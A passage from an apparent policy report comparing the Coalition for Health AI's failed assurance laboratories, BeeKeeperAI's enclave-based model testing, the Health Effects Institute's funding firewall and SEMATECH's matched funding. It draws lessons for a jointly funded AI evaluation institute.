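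Both officials also sat on CHAI's nine-member board, without votes. The government had reason to be interested, because the FDA did not have the staff to do the work. When CHAI launched as a non-profit in March 2024, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said that assessing medical AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA", as Fierce Healthcare reported.

That month CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he expected about 30 laboratories to be set up within the year. In Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, he compared the plan to Consumer Reports, the American magazine of independent product tests. Each laboratory would hold data on patients from its own part of the country, and CHAI would publish a report card on every model in a public registry. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* added that the laboratories would look for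 bias, check performance in different groups of patients, simulate a model's use in a hospital and monitor it after purchase.

### What the members still had to ask

In October 2024, about ten months after the proposal first appeared, some 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the laboratories would work. Anderson was telling reporters that two would be running by the end of the year, and 32 organisations had shown interest in becoming laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* shows that much was still undecided.

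The members did not know who the laboratories' main customers would be. A developer might want a test before applying to the FDA, but many medical algorithms never need the FDA's authorisation. A hospital might want a product tested before buying it. Large hospitals also build models for their own patients, and it was unclear why they would send those to an outside laboratory.

They also had not agreed on who would pay. If developers paid, they might expect approval in return, and they would probably add the cost to their prices. If hospitals paid, the test would be more independent, but a rural hospital could not afford it. One doctor suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share rising over time. Each laboratory also had to decide whether to specialize. One that learned a single type of product thoroughly might not get enough business to survive, but one that tested everything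 from image readers to billing software would test less well.

The participants were also still discussing how laboratories should disclose conflicts of interest. CHAI's draft certification rules, published days earlier and based on an international standard for testing laboratories, already required disclosure of conflicts between a laboratory and a developer, according to CHAI (2024). But disclosure would not remove the conflicts. CHAI expected to put laboratories in institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. These institutions are among the most prolific developers of medical algorithms, so a hospital with its own sepsis model could end up testing a start-up's competing model.

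That was also why companies worried about their intellectual property, since a promise of confidentiality is less reliable when the people making it could profit from what they learn.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

In May 2025, CHAI certified its first testing service. The software company BeeKeeperAI would run it, using patient records from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. The service would begin by testing models for chronic heart failure.

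BeeKeeperAI's product, EscrowAI, runs a developer's model on a hospital's records without revealing the model to the hospital or the records to the developer. The developer and the hospital first agree in writing on what the model does, what data it needs and what the results should contain. The hospital assembles suitable records, encrypts them and keeps them in its own cloud account. The developer encrypts the model before uploading it.

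EscrowAI then creates an enclave, a region of a computer's memory that the processor keeps encrypted and closed to other software on the machine, including the software that runs the machine. Before the test, a check called attestation confirms that the enclave is genuine and unaltered. The model and the records can be read only inside the enclave. After the model runs, the enclave produces a report on the model's performance, and the system destroys the enclave. Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023) explains that only the report leaves the enclave, and that a tamper-proof log records which version of the model ran on which data.

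This deals well with the fear of copying, because the hospital cannot take the model, the developer cannot read the patients' records, and BeeKeeperAI can see neither. Microsoft, which sells the underlying cloud service, says the system worked this way in a June 2021 trial with data held in two places. The arrangement also makes cheating harder, since developers cannot tune a model to test records they have not seen.

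BeeKeeperAI's vice president of product claimed to be able to prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had never seen the test data, but the log can show only that the developer did not get the records through EscrowAI. The developer might have seen the same patients' records in an earlier research project with the hospital.

### What the operator must still be trusted with

Both sides still have to trust the equipment. BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) lists Intel and AMD processors, Microsoft's cloud and an outside company that manages the encryption keys. A serious flaw in any of them, or in BeeKeeperAI's own software, could expose both the model and the records.

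The report could also leak patients' details. A dishonest developer could build a model that hides them in its results, so EscrowAI limits what a report may contain, and the hospital approves the report before it is released. This approval protects patients, but it also gives the hospital some control over the findings.

A larger problem is that encryption cannot fix poor data. If a hospital leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose, the model will get an inflated score and the log will accurately record that score. Under the terms in CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the hospital itself vouches that the records meet the agreed specification. Hospitals and developers must declare their conflicts of interest, and neither may tie payment to a favourable result. A hospital that supplies data and also sells models must keep the two activities separate.

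BeeKeeperAI has to enforce these rules on its own customers. If it fails to, CHAI can issue a warning, then suspend its certification for three months, then withdraw it for at least a year. The Icahn School is an investor in BeeKeeperAI, so BeeKeeperAI was supposed to enforce the rules on one of its own shareholders. CHAI and BeeKeeperAI disclosed the investment, and there is no sign that it affected any test, but an independent auditor would have been a better choice.

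The operator's fees seem less of a worry because they depend on the length of the project and the number of places where the data are stored. An institute for general AI could copy much of this design to test one company's model on another company's incident records. It would need to support larger models, though, since EscrowAI's listed scope extends only to "small- to medium-sized" language models.

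CHAI had promised that test results would be public. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that, when the service opened, a CHAI spokesperson said the vendor could decide whether and when to publish them. A developer could therefore pay for a test and not disclose that its product had failed.

### Was it a cartel?

Start-ups and their investors objected to the laboratories almost as soon as CHAI announced them. Politico reported that they had not been included in the planning (Reader, 2024). At a congressional hearing in May 2024, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the plan did not "pass the smell test" and showed signs of attempted regulatory capture. In June, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small companies a place in its governance. Tripathi and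 Tazbaz left the board within weeks. Tripathi said a new post coordinating AI across the health department could create conflicts, while the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that big companies were using safety as a pretext to seize the market, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Her firm invests in start-ups, so it also had a stake in the argument.

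In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the Biden administration had let CHAI and the large technology companies behind it "regulate and stifle" young health technology firms. They called this "regulatory outsourcing" and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., endorsed the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

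The main charge was wrong if taken literally. CHAI never had power to regulate, its tests were voluntary, and the two federal officials had left its board fifteen months earlier. Michael Pencina, a co-founder, said large technology companies had one of the board's seven votes. Anderson told Gizmodo that 700 of the 3,000 members were start-ups and each company got only one seat in a working group.

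The critics did have a point about influence. As founding partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors, while start-ups did not. A voluntary test can also become compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy untested products. O'Neill told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors", a reasonable objection to laboratories inside hospitals that sell or develop AI. That objection applied more to Duke and Mayo Clinic than to Google, although most of the political argument was about the technology companies.

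The plan also looked more official than CHAI's voluntary status suggests. Federal officials had helped write it. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, then deputy health secretary, announced that the government would launch a national network of assurance laboratories, and Anderson claimed not to know what that meant. A strategy that the health department published days before President Trump took office cited the journal proposal and raised the possibility of new rules to encourage public-private testing. Companies could reasonably suspect that the voluntary tests would become mandatory, and they had no public process for objecting.

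The Trump administration also has close contacts with industry. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* described a private online workspace where officials and AI industry insiders planned a campaign to get Americans to manage their health care through apps. CHAI, by contrast, published its draft standards and the names of its board members.

### Who left, and when

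Microsoft and Amazon, two of CHAI's founding partners, left around the time of the October attack. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* (February 2026) presents their departure as a consequence of the attack. But STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reports that, by 10 October, Amazon had not renewed its membership, Microsoft was still reviewing its own, and neither company had linked its decision to the administration. Companies that sell to the government had an obvious reason to distance themselves from CHAI, but they would also have had reason to leave a group whose main project had collapsed.

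Anderson said that no hospital or other care provider left, and that several joined. Hospitals had also helped fund CHAI. Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins were among the health systems that pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare. Some start-ups gave CHAI a share of their revenue instead of a membership fee, on terms that remain private. If CHAI recommended any of these start-ups to hospitals for testing or monitoring, it would earn more when hospitals took its advice.

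### Politics, demand or design?

The October 2025 attack came too late to have caused the laboratory plan's collapse. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, when CHAI believed it was on good terms with the new administration. Anderson attended a White House event on AI in July 2025. CHAI did not announce a change of direction until June 2025, and Anderson was still telling members that month that the laboratories were "not dead".

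Politics could have mattered earlier, though. The laboratories needed either customers who wanted the test or a government that required it, and the 2024 election made a requirement much less likely. This is a plausible guess, but Anderson does not give it as a reason, and no public record shows that CHAI's leaders discussed it.

CHAI says it abandoned the laboratories because demand was weak. Anderson said it had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want products tested before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring products already in use. One wealthy hospital told Anderson that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals do need this monitoring, because a model can get worse as their patients or equipment change. CHAI later endorsed companies that help hospitals keep track of their AI tools.

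This account suits CHAI because it presents a failure as a response to members' wishes. Monitoring was also in the original plan, so CHAI had not overlooked it. But there is independent evidence that few developers wanted the test. When BeeKeeperAI's service opened, it had no models to test and none in the pipeline. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said many start-ups were not ready, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves".

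Hospitals still want evidence that AI tools work. In June 2026 the health department said that the sector had asked for its help in evaluating them (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Anderson now argues that the lack of such evidence is the industry's biggest obstacle, and is looking to state-run test programmes to provide it (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The laboratories seem to have offered hospitals the wrong kind of evidence.

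The service that opened in 2025 used data meant to represent the whole country and could not test a model on a particular hospital's patients. Suppose a heart failure model catches 90% of patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, 180 of the model's 260 alarms (69%) are right. In a general clinic where 20 of 1,000 have it, 18 of 116 alarms (16%) are right. A doctor in the second clinic would soon ignore the alarms. The error rates may also change from place to place, which is why Califf, quoted in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), said that AI needs validation "in the situation in which it's being used".

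Poor design therefore explains most of the failure, including much of the weak demand. Developers had to pay for a test that could embarrass them, while hospitals would get a result that might not apply to their patients and that the developer could keep private. Politics made recovery harder by removing the prospect of public money or a legal requirement to use the laboratories, and probably by making large companies more nervous about taking part. Even a supportive government, though, would have had to fix the same defects before making the laboratories mandatory.

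A narrower version of the idea may do better. In October 2025 the American Heart Association announced a laboratory, run with the data company Dandelion Health, that tests only models for heart disease and related conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* described it as smaller and better defined than CHAI's plan. Limiting the subject avoids having to choose between breadth and depth, and as far as is known, the association does not sell a rival model. The laboratory still has to persuade developers to use it.

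CHAI has moved on to guidance, and its 2026 projects do not revive the national laboratory network. In February 2026 it was renaming its certification scheme a "Partner Program" and told the companies in it to stop calling themselves certified. In May it released playbooks on managing AI in hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July it started an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August it set up a group on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

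The secure enclave may be the most useful thing left from the attempt. It runs inside a hospital's own cloud account, so in principle a hospital could use it to test a vendor's model on its own patients' data before signing a contract. The hospital would pay for the test and see the results, and the vendor would keep its model secret. A small hospital would still need someone to prepare the data and help with the cost, and public money could help with both.

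## The Health Effects Institute: half government money, half car makers' money

The Coalition for Health AI never settled who should pay for its tests, and it planned to put laboratories in hospitals that built rival products. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has dealt with similar problems for much longer. HEI is a non-profit that studies how air pollution affects health. Since 1980 it has taken money from both the car industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates that industry. It has funded more than 390 research projects, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024), and some of their findings have helped justify tighter pollution limits.

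### Duelling experts

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were already on bad terms, and the new requirement added to their disputes. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls the result "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The EPA was not going to trust a car maker's study that found no harm, and car makers had reason to doubt research from an agency that wanted stricter rules.

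The EPA's administrator and the heads of the car companies discussed a joint body in 1978 and 1979, and HEI opened in 1980. The law helps explain why the companies agreed. It required them to spend money on health research anyway, and research was more useful to them if the regulator would believe it. The EPA paid only half the cost of the studies.

HEI's first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered the Justice Department to fire, and he stayed until 2001. The vice chair was Donald Kennedy, a biologist who had recently run the Food and Drug Administration. Neither the car makers nor the EPA could easily dismiss either man as favoring the other side.

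### Splitting the industry's half

The EPA and the vehicle makers are supposed to contribute equally to HEI's core programme. HEI's descriptions of this split have become a little looser over the years. Its vice president told a Senate committee that the EPA and industry funded it "jointly and equally" (O'Keefe (2002), in *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*). Ten years later, its president told a House subcommittee that the funding was "joint and balanced" (Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*). The institute's *HEI Sponsors* says it "typically receives balanced funding" from the two.

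That list names 24 vehicle and engine makers, including Toyota, Ford and the diesel engine maker Cummins, but does not show how they split the cost. Industry contributed $5.25 million in the year to June 2025, or about $219,000 per company if 24 companies paid equally. If they paid in proportion to sales, a company with 16% of the market would owe $840,000 and one with 1% would owe $52,500. A fixed formula of either kind prevents a company from paying extra to win favour or less to show displeasure. HEI could let outsiders check this by publishing the formula and each company's payment.

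Contributions are voluntary, so some companies benefit without paying. Tesla is not on the list, although its cars also shed particles from their tyres and brakes. Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR were on it but are not among the sponsors in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). A compulsory levy would deal with this but would require a law.

### Brake dust goes through the firewall

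HEI lets sponsors comment on what it should study but excludes them from every later stage. The research on tyre and brake particles is an example.

Every five years HEI writes a research plan after consulting the EPA, the companies, environmental groups, state agencies and scientists. The plan for 2020 to 2025 included the health effects of pollution from sources other than the tailpipe, such as tyre and brake wear, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. A car maker could argue for or against studying brake dust during the consultation, but once HEI has settled the plan, the company has no say over which scientists get the money, how they do the work or what they conclude.

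HEI's Research Committee then invites applications from scientists anywhere. Outside specialists score the applications, the committee picks the winners, and the board checks that the process was fair before giving final approval. When HEI asked for studies of air pollution and COVID-19 in 2020, it received 45 letters of intent, invited ten full proposals and funded five, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Chris Griffiths of Queen Mary University of London is one of the scientists HEI funds to study brake dust and similar emissions. His work looks at how they affect the airways of people with asthma.

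The Research Committee also supervises each study. By the end, its members have chosen the scientists, approved the design and perhaps suggested changes, so they would naturally like the study to have been a good idea. HEI therefore has a separate Review Committee, which plays no part in choosing or supervising studies and sees the work only when the scientists submit a final report. The report must cover every analysis, including those that found nothing, and HEI can inspect the underlying data. The Review Committee writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report, free of charge.

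HEI Energy, a newer branch that studies oil and gas production, uses the same two-committee structure and adds outside peer review before publication. It also publishes a summary of each study for non-scientists.

Publishing every result matters as much as separating the committees. Suppose HEI funds ten studies of brake dust, and three find harm. If a sponsor could block publication of those three, the other seven could all be honestly reported and still give a false overall picture. HEI's scientists may also publish in journals, which gives unwelcome results another way to be published.

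In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies and about $400,000 on reviewing them, or roughly 8 cents for each dollar of research. Planning and choosing studies cost another $816,000. An AI institute should therefore be able to afford a separate review committee, unless its reviews cost much more than HEI's.

### Who appoints the committees

The sponsors' main power is over the board, since the EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors must both agree to its members. The board then appoints the two committees without asking the sponsors. A car maker that wanted a friendlier Research Committee would first have to change the board, which would need the EPA's consent. The EPA would likewise need the core industry sponsors' consent. In 2025, all 11 members of the Research Committee worked at universities.

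This arrangement relies on the two sponsors wanting different things. If a government came to share the industry's view of pollution rules, the two could agree on a board that suited them both, and the firewall would not stop them. HEI's protection in that case would be the time it takes to replace the board and then its committees, and the embarrassment of doing so in public.

The firewall is also less complete among the scientists, because air pollution research is a small field. Sara Adar of the University of Michigan and Scott Weichenthal of McGill University both sat on the Review Committee in 2025, and both have led studies with HEI money. Such reviewers know the subject well, but they may want another grant from the committee whose choices they are judging. HEI Energy has written policies on disclosing and managing these conflicts when it forms committees and invites reviewers. Britain's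 Alignment Project could adopt similar policies for its advisers.

HEI also does not take positions on policy. Greenbaum explained that the board worried that doing so would make later findings look biased. If HEI had called for a stricter limit on soot, for example, and then published a study linking soot to heart disease, critics could say it was defending its earlier position.

### Reopening the Six Cities study

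HEI's best-known work was a check on two studies of air pollution and death rates by other researchers. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A larger study, which used American Cancer Society records on more than 500,000 adults, found a difference of 17% between the most and least polluted cities.

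In 1997 the EPA relied heavily on the two studies when it set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The limits would be expensive for industry, and industry groups and members of Congress questioned the studies' reliability and wanted the raw data. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and records of where people lived, what illnesses they had and when they died can identify them even without names.

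The EPA, industry and Congress all called for an independent reanalysis, according to Greenbaum. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise one and agreed to open their data to a team HEI would choose. HEI held a competition and selected a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team had access to all the data but had to protect the participants' privacy, so the companies that had demanded the records received only the team's conclusions.

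Krewski's team first compared a sample of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found some errors, but none that mattered much. It then repeated the original calculations. The difference in death rates came out at 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% for the American Cancer Society study.

Getting the same numbers from the same data rules out fraud and most mistakes, but the original method could still have been wrong. The team therefore tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out, such as local income and climate. They still found a link between pollution and death, though it was weaker among people with more education. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with higher death rates, and adjusting for it reduced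 the apparent effect of the particles. HEI published all of these findings in 2000.

The EPA used the results in later decisions on air pollution, and the World Health Organization used them in its first full estimates of deaths and illness from air pollution. Vehicle makers kept funding HEI, and O'Keefe still described the funding as equal in 2002. That is decent evidence that they accepted the process, though they had less to lose than some industries. The limits on fine particles also affected power stations and factories, whose owners did not fund HEI's core programme.

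Some critics never accepted that a trusted intermediary could take the place of public data. In 2018, under the first Trump administration, the EPA proposed a rule that could have stopped it from relying on studies whose data were not public. The rule might have excluded the Six Cities study, even though HEI's team had checked it. In May 2020 HEI staff and committee members objected that the agency would lose very strong studies only because their data were restricted. A federal court threw the rule out in early 2021.

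HEI objected a month after a new $25 million EPA grant began, so it was willing to disagree with its largest sponsor. The objection also shows that the ban on policy positions is open to interpretation. HEI could reasonably treat the proposed rule as a question about how to use science, but the rule's supporters would have called HEI's comments a policy position.

### Four finished projects in six years

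The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined HEI in 1986. *Air Quality Standards*, GAO's report, found that officials in both the EPA and the industry considered HEI's work credible, objective and of high quality. The auditors agreed about the quality and found no reason to stop the funding. They also noted that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, which only reflects the equal split in funding.

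Six years after its founding, HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects, which had an estimated total cost of $15 million. It expected to report on 28 more by the end of the year. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy. The auditors recommended more open discussion between the EPA and HEI to increase the number of relevant projects.

This is a real drawback of the firewall. If sponsors cannot choose the studies, some studies will answer questions the sponsors are not asking. Some of that research may prove useful later, and what an agency considers relevant depends on which rules it is writing at the time. But a government that pays half the budget will want some of its own questions answered, and HEI's five-year plan allows that without letting sponsors choose the scientists.

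GAO's report is valuable partly because much of the writing about HEI comes from HEI or people with ties to it. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) discusses bodies that work between scientists and policymakers. Two of its seven authors knew the subject well but were hardly disinterested. Charles Powers had been HEI's first executive director, and Terry Keating later managed the EPA's grant to HEI.

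### Still slow

HEI still takes years to publish research. Kai Chen of Yale studied deaths during the COVID-19 lockdowns of early 2020, when traffic and pollution fell, and HEI published his report in March 2025. It published a report on pollution and COVID-19 hospital admissions in October 2025, and a third study, on COVID-19 in California, was still in review at the end of that year. Griffiths's report on brake dust was also in review then, as the five-year plan that had listed the subject was being replaced by the next one.

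Findings can arrive too late to inform the decision they were meant for. HEI paid three teams to study whether pollution below existing limits still harms people. The teams used data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. When the EPA reviewed its fine-particle limit in 2020, it had early results from the American and Canadian teams, but HEI's reviewers had not finished reviewing the full reports. The agency's staff recommended a tighter limit, but the agency kept the old one.

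Finished reports might not have changed that decision, since the agency was already overruling its own staff. In February 2024, under a different president, the EPA lowered the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and HEI says its studies informed the change. This is also good evidence of HEI's independence, because car makers helped fund an institute whose research supported a stricter standard.

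### What sponsors can still influence

Sponsors have more influence over which subjects HEI studies than over its results. According to a grant description on HigherGov, a site that compiles data on federal awards, HEI's main objective is to fund research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". HEI itself describes a wide consultation, which makes the sponsors sound less powerful. In 2024 HEI also announced a committee to advise on which new technologies and fuels deserve study, with members from government agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations.

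An industry with this kind of access could press for research on wood smoke or wildfires, which are real problems that do not involve cars. According to Watson's *Project History and Organization*, HEI's early charter covered only motor vehicle emissions. The current one adds "other environmental pollutants". The wider charter makes scientific sense, because people breathe a mixture of pollutants, but it also gives sponsors more ways to steer attention away from cars.

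The projects HEI has chosen don't suggest that this has happened on a large scale. It has studied diesel exhaust since its first decade. One of its 2025 reports, by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while short-term local measures against traffic congestion had done little. But a list of completed studies leaves out any ideas that were dropped during consultation. HEI could publish every sponsor's comments on the draft plan, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

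Companies also gain some reputation from taking part. In its appeal for new funders, HEI offers organisations the chance to "associate themselves with expertise and leadership". This benefit is fairly harmless as long as sponsors get it whether or not they like the results. Companies' money played a much more harmful role in the NIH's alcohol trial.

### The government's half shrinks

HEI no longer gets half of its core funding from the government. The figures below are from its accounts, in millions of dollars. The industry column may include some money from oil companies, which the accounts do not list separately.

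| Year to June | EPA core grants | Industry | EPA's share of the two | EPA energy contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 53% | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 45% | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 30% | 5.1 |

Part of the fall in 2025 may be due to timing. One EPA grant ended on 31 March 2025 and the next began on 1 September, and income also dipped in 2020, when a new grant replaced an earlier one. But the 2025 grant is also smaller. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for five years in 2011, according to Pollution Online's *EPA Awards $25M To Improve Air Quality* (2011). It gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and again for the five years after that. The September 2025 award is for $15 million, or $3 million a year. If industry keeps paying about $5.3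 million a year, the government's share of core funding will be about 36%.

The EPA has also dismantled the office that managed HEI's grants, the Office of Research and Development. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced the closure in July 2025. A Senate committee voted 26 to 2 for a spending bill that would have protected the office's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Cuts and Layoffs Rejected by Senate Spending Panel* (2025), but the reorganisation went ahead. By June 2026 the agency had set up a new science office under the administrator and was placing scientists in the offices that run its programmes, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin at EPA Research Science Hearing*.

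HEI's new grant comes from one of those programme offices, the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules on air pollution. That office already sponsored HEI, so the change is smaller than it looks, but it does bring the people paying for the science closer to the people who have to defend the rules. HigherGov lists the grant's official goals, which include clean air, American "energy dominance" and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". These are the agency's general slogans and may have no effect on the research. Still, protecting car industry jobs is an odd goal for a grant to an impartial pollution institute.

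The EPA still supplied about 56% of HEI's total income in the year to June 2025, including contracts for energy research, which more than doubled that year. But a grant supports the recipient's own programme, while a contract normally buys work that the agency has asked for. The money has therefore shifted from grants to contracts, which give HEI less freedom, though HEI Energy says that its sponsors do not select, supervise or evaluate its studies.

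HEI has been covering part of the gap from its reserves. In the year to June 2025 it spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years. It is looking for new funders, and charities might restore the balance. But car makers originally paid for HEI's research because their regulator, the EPA, would believe it, and charities would not replace the EPA in that respect.

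### Would it work for AI?

AI companies and their critics distrust each other's evidence much as car makers and the EPA did in the 1970s. An institute that both sides paid for, with a board that both accepted, could produce results that neither could easily dismiss. AI has only a few leading developers, so it should be fairly easy for them to agree on how to split the cost, but the institute would depend more on each company's money. If five companies shared half of the budget equally, each would supply 10% of the total, compared with about 2% if 24 did.

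However, the car makers had a legal duty to test, so they had to choose between joint research and separate research that the regulator would not trust. No federal law imposes a similar duty on American AI developers, so they can spend nothing on outside research. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. An institute modelled on HEI might raise money from companies more easily there.

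The vehicles on the road also change slowly. Almost half of the trucks and buses on American roads in 2024 dated from before 2010, so a five-year study still describes vehicles in use. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so an AI institute could keep two separate committees but would have to publish test results within weeks, perhaps with the reviewers' commentary following later. HEI's full procedure would suit questions that outlast any single model, such as whether a way of monitoring AI agents catches dangerous behaviour.

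Finally, HEI's scientists rarely need a car maker's permission. Anyone can put an air monitor beside a road, and the health records come from hospitals, governments and universities. HEI's firewall therefore has to control only funders' influence. It would not help if an AI developer withheld its newest model.

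## SEMATECH: matched funding and the limits of what rivals will share

Anyone who wants to improve how computer chips are made has to learn from the companies that make them. SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a research consortium that 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, founded in 1987 with government support to improve chip manufacturing. Each company regarded its own manufacturing process as a valuable secret, and the members soon found that they would not share these secrets even within the consortium, so they changed what it worked on.

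SEMATECH was meant to help American industry compete with Japan, which became the largest producer of semiconductors in 1985. It did not have to protect the public from its members' products, so it is a better example of how rivals cooperate than of how an institute stays independent of its members.

### One per cent of sales

Congress gave the Defense Department $100 million for SEMATECH in each of fiscal years 1988 and 1989, about half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. The member companies had to supply at least the other half. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), an outside accountant had to certify the members' contributions before the government released its money. State and local aid counted towards the public half, so the companies planned to match the value of the buildings the University of Texas had provided.

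According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its previous year's semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. If a company mainly made electronic equipment, its payment was based on the value of the chips it bought. Because of the limits, a company with sales of $50 million paid 2% of its sales, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%.

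Because the formula was published, members did not have to argue each year about who should pay what. Members also had to give two years' notice before leaving, which gave the consortium time to adjust.

The government had planned to contribute for five years but continued for nine. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that members paid more than $850 million in dues between 1987 and 1996, and that the government paid roughly the same. Federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996, after the American industry had recovered and Congress had become more sceptical of such programmes. In *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO had criticised the lack of criteria for deciding when to end the subsidy.

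*Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, points out an advantage of matched funding: companies are unlikely to spend their own money on irrelevant research. SEMATECH and the Health Effects Institute both relied on equal contributions, but SEMATECH had nothing like the institute's firewall. Company representatives ran SEMATECH's board, and the official from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the grant, had no vote. Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but almost two years later the council still had not met because the Defense Department had not put forward the industry members.

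Before signing an agreement in 1988, DARPA made SEMATECH promise clearer milestones and commit a fifth of its budget to outside projects. Leaving the rest of the agenda to industry was reasonable when the aim was to make better chips, but it would be riskier in an AI safety institute, where the people harmed by a neglected problem may not be the companies' customers.

### AT&T keeps its recipe

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget at its own factory in Austin, Texas, where it would develop advanced production methods for all its members. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, in which machines coat, etch and bake a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. The machine settings and the order of the steps make up a company's process, or recipe. A good recipe raises the yield, the share of chips that work.

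To start quickly, SEMATECH borrowed a manufacturing process for memory chips from AT&T, which also sent partly finished wafers and temporary staff. The consortium succeeded in making the chips. But AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed process data with the other members, and SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that those members would gain nothing from further improvements in yield. For the next stage, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to design new test chips, intending to give all members the process data. An AI institute could similarly commission a model for shared experiments instead of asking a developer to hand over a commercial one.

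In its second year, SEMATECH turned from improving its members' processes to improving the machines and materials they bought. Ham and colleagues attribute the change mainly to members' reluctance to share their processes. GAO emphasises a 1989 internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. These explanations are compatible, since secrecy made the original plan difficult and the suppliers' decline gave members a problem they could work on without revealing their processes. By 1991, about 48% of SEMATECH's budget supported outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers.

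A more reliable etching machine helped every SEMATECH member, and each could still use it in its own way. In Webre's analysis, rivals could agree on improving equipment because it mainly affected competition among their suppliers. The suppliers then had reason to worry about their own secrets, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to their premises and generally let them keep the resulting intellectual property. A later Japanese consortium, Selete, tested competing machines in one laboratory and had to put temporary barriers between them.

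### Engineers on loan

By September 1989, 181 engineers and managers on loan from member companies filled 51% of the posts in SEMATECH's operating divisions. They typically stayed for two years. Each company sent between 3 and 27 people, roughly in line with its dues, and SEMATECH reimbursed their salaries. It also promised not to hire them permanently without their employers' consent, because companies would otherwise have been reluctant to send their best people.

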